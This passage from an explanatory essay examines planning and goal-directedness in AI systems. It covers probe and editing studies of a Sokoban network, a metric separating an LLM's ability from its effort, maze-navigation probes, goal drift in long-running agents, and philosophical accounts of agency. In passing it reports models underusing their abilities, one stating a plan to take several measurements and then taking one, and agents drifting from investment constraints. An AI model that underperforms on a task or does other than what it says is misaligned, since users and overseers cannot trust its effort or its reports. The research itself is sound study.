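The probe gives the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. The researchers checked this by training similar probes on the board instead of the network's internal numbers, and these did much worse. The network's internal numbers therefore contained information about moves it had not yet made.

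When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of paths to consider. With three choices at each step and a target ten steps away, a search from one end could have to consider $3^{10}=59{,}049$ paths, while two five-step searches that meet in the middle would consider only $2\times3^5=486$.

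The network also revised its plans. In one puzzle it first planned a short route that pushed a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and made the puzzle unsolvable. Over the next few ticks, it replaced this route with a longer one that worked. In other puzzles it changed which box would go to which target. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

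Next, the researchers made the network stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted its later moves more accurately as the ticks passed. This might only mean that the network was settling on a plan, without its plans getting any better. But Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during training. Copies whose plans were easier to decode also solved more additional puzzles when given extra ticks.

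### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If adding up the weights $w_k$ times the numbers $g$ gives the score for answer $k$, adding the weights themselves to the numbers must raise that score:

$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=w_k\cdot g+w_k\cdot w_k$$

The researchers used puzzles with a short route and a long route. The network normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made similar changes using random weights.

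| Layer edited | Player takes long route | With random weights | Box takes long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers changed the content of a plan and the network's behaviour changed to match, so the network acts on its plans. This kind of evidence is still missing for the sweeps in rats' brains.

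In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of them store the plan. When the researchers erased the values these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the carried-over values from the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing them from 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

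If a "push right" channel is active at one square, the network's connections tend to activate it at the next square to the right. The connections therefore encode where a box will be after each push, which is part of an internal model. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. Competing routes also inhibit one another until the strongest wins, as the groups of neurons for moving forwards and turning do in *C. elegans*. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle when Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

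"Model-free" describes how such a network learns, but the network can still end up with a partial model. Richens and colleagues' theorem would also lead us to expect this of a sufficiently flexible agent. The network has no language and no record of particular past puzzles. It did start with some useful structure, since its internal numbers line up with the squares of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

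The network also pursues only one kind of outcome. Its plans change with the targets' locations, but Bush and colleagues didn't test whether it would stop sending boxes to a target that had become worthless. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of planning than of sensitivity to an outcome's current value.

### Ability and effort in language models

Changing a language model's goal takes only a sentence, but if it then does badly, it may have lacked the necessary ability or failed to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to separate the two. They compare a model's actual result on a task with the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities:

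$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and a model that could reach 18 cm builds one of 17 cm. It scores $2/3$ because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices. A less capable model that builds the tallest tower it can, at 16.5 cm, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

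The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

- **Gathering information:** Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Thinking hard:** Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Planning and executing:** Build those two towers as well, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
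- **Everything together:** Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested it separately on parts of each task, such as measuring one block, and simulated the combined result. A single measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements reduces that error to 0.2 cm.

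Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took one per block. People with goal neglect can similarly state a rule without following it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell short of what its measuring ability allowed.

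These scores are out of date, because much more capable models have replaced all eight. The method is still useful, though "unwillingness" is only one explanation for a low score. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so that it traded accuracy against another goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

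### Looking inside a language model as it navigates

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no detectable difference, which suggests the model was responding to the route to the goal rather than to incidental features of the layout.

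The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to unlock a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually help. If so, an association from training was competing with the current goal, as reading a word competes with naming its ink colour in the Stroop task.

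The researchers then used probes to decode the model's map of the maze and its upcoming moves, before and after it wrote out its reasoning.

| Decoded correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | about 75% | about 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Less than before reasoning |

Guessing among the four directions would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. After the model reasoned, its activity contained more information about its next move but less about the maze and the rest of the route.

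The decoded maps were blurry, but they helped explain some mistakes. On average across the mazes, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. Some of this could be chance, because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, and an inaccurate map could easily make a bad move look good.

Arghal and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity at the places where they had read the information. Editing a single layer had no effect, and they could shift the model's choices only by editing all the layers at once. They showed that the model contains information about the maze and its own future moves, but not that it uses the decoded map and plan to choose those moves. The evidence for planning is therefore stronger for the Sokoban network.

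### Keeping to a goal for hours

A maze takes only a few moves, and the goal stays in the prompt throughout. Agents that work for hours are a better test of goal maintenance. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a complete browser game from a written description. A typical run took several hours and about 1,000 calls to the language model. The software condensed the record of earlier work several times during a run, so details of the original instructions could have been lost.

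The researchers divided the work logs into quarters and had another language model judge whether sampled steps still served the task.

| Agent's model | Steps serving the task, all runs | First quarter, large games | Last quarter, large games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 84.5% | 96.2% |

If the agents had gradually forgotten what they were doing, the figures should have fallen over time. Most of Kimi K3's lapses were about how to work, such as starting to write code when told only to plan. Excluding these lapses raises its overall figure to 99.3%.

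In the last quarter of large games, 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps followed its original plan. Nearly all the other steps still served the goal, typically because someone had approved extra work after the agent wrote the plan.

These agents keep to a goal much better than they achieve it. The best scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. Bai and colleagues found that players preferred games made by agents that had tested the running game over games made by agents that had mostly checked the code. The agents had a written plan to refer to, and the task gave them little reason to do anything else, so the results don't show how well they would keep to a goal that conflicted with another attractive one.

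Earlier agents pursued their goals less steadily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into an unproductive loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to how full the model's context window was, so running out of memory doesn't explain them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) distinguishes drifting from a goal through action and through inaction. An agent told to invest only in environmentally friendly companies might buy shares in a polluter, or it might fail to sell polluters' shares it already holds. In the research the paper summarises, drift through inaction was more common.

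Those results also describe older models, but the underlying problem remains. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable, and that an agent with a plan may not follow it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That is indirect evidence about goal maintenance, since an agent can also fail a long task because one step is too difficult.

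### Are the goals the system's own?

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some artificial systems already act for reasons. Systems that learn from rewards can qualify as minimal agents. Those that use forward search also represent what each action would lead to and what that outcome is worth, and they choose on that basis. Butlin counts this as acting for reasons because, given the system's goals, these facts count in favour of the action.

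Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this describes goal-directed control, which is only part of agency. For Dung, acting for reasons involves having beliefs that the system can combine flexibly and revise, and the reasons must be the system's own. Being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them would be enough to make them its own, though Dung leaves open whether there are other ways. Dung therefore grades agency along five dimensions:

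| Dimension | What it measures | Who has at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out some states and avoiding others | All living things, chess programs |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without someone's prompting, and learning | All animals, game-playing programs that learn |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | All animals, some robots |
| Planning | Linking decisions over time to reach a goal | Scrub-jays, systems that learn from rewards |
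| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps some other animals |

The first dimension is basic, because a robot that moves at random isn't an agent without goals, even if it can start by itself and knock things over. Dung's scheme also shows why a single verdict on language agents would be misleading. The game-building agents need a prompt to start, which counts against their autonomy, but they then spend hours making decisions that depend on one another. On Davoody Beni's definition, their agency would instead depend mainly on whether they model the outcomes of actions they haven't taken.

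Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a history of learning can give a system goals of its own, much as natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood. This is one reply to the common objection that a goal set by training or a prompt belongs only to the developer or user. The learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. A program that learns to play Atari games meets this condition because some moves earn nothing immediately but are necessary for a high score later. A program that labels photos doesn't, since its label for one photo has no effect on which photo comes next.

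This standard excludes a thermostat because it doesn't learn. It also excludes the current-worth chooser at the fork, because its designer supplied its table and its choices don't affect what it faces next. It doesn't exclude a system just because someone else arranged its training. A guide dog's trainer teaches it to stop at the kerb for the trainer's own purposes, but stopping is still the dog's action.

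A language agent given a goal in a prompt is like an employee given an instruction. Neither chose the goal, but both can select actions to achieve it. However, employees usually have their own reasons for following instructions, such as wanting to be paid, and a language agent may have none. The fact that the goal came from someone else is therefore a weak argument that these systems don't select actions for goals. It is a stronger reason to doubt that anything matters to them, which is the more important question for their moral standing.

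### Could a text predictor just be imitating an agent?

Language models first learn to predict the next word in text written by people. People pursue goals, so a good predictor might produce text that sounds goal-directed without pursuing any goal. Butlin agrees that a model trained only this way is not an agent. During training, its predictions don't affect what text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for its effect on later text.

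Butlin applies the same reasoning to a network that learns by copying the moves of a successful game-playing agent. The network might make exactly the same moves, but it wouldn't be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to instrumental value. This argument has less force against a language model that developers then train with rewards for completing multi-step tasks, since its early actions in that training affect what it encounters later.

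Two Sokoban networks could have identical connections even though one learned from rewards and the other by copying. They would form the same plans, and editing those plans would change their behaviour in the same way. On Butlin's view, only the network that learned from rewards is an agent. On the definition of selection used here, either both select actions for a goal or neither does, because a change of goal would affect them equally. A system's history may still matter for other purposes, such as deciding what its goals are or whether it is malfunctioning.

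Imitation can also involve planning. A list of moves is enough to reproduce a chess player's old games, but imitating the player well in new positions may require working out what good moves would lead to. Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system does this, because that depends on what happens inside it.

### What a working machine can prove

The Sokoban network is enough on its own to show that a system can plan without language, memories of particular events or a designer who built in planning. Language agents are less useful for showing what planning can occur without. Their hardware and training are very unlike a human life, but they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and may have picked up human ways of organising a task from it.

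A built system that plans doesn't reveal how animals plan. The Sokoban network extends routes from the boxes and the targets at once, whereas the sweeps in a rat's hippocampus start from the rat. Two systems can also choose equally well by different methods, as the value-based choosers did before the meal. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with people on ten broad abilities, including executive functions, which cover planning and inhibition. They deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and expect that some aspects of human thinking may not matter for machines. A high score on their planning tests would therefore be evidence that a system can plan, but not that it imagines future scenes.

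These experiments also don't directly show whether a system experiences anything. Dung defines all five dimensions without mentioning experience, so that researchers can study agency without first settling which systems are conscious. Dung treats whether some forms of agency require consciousness as an open empirical question.
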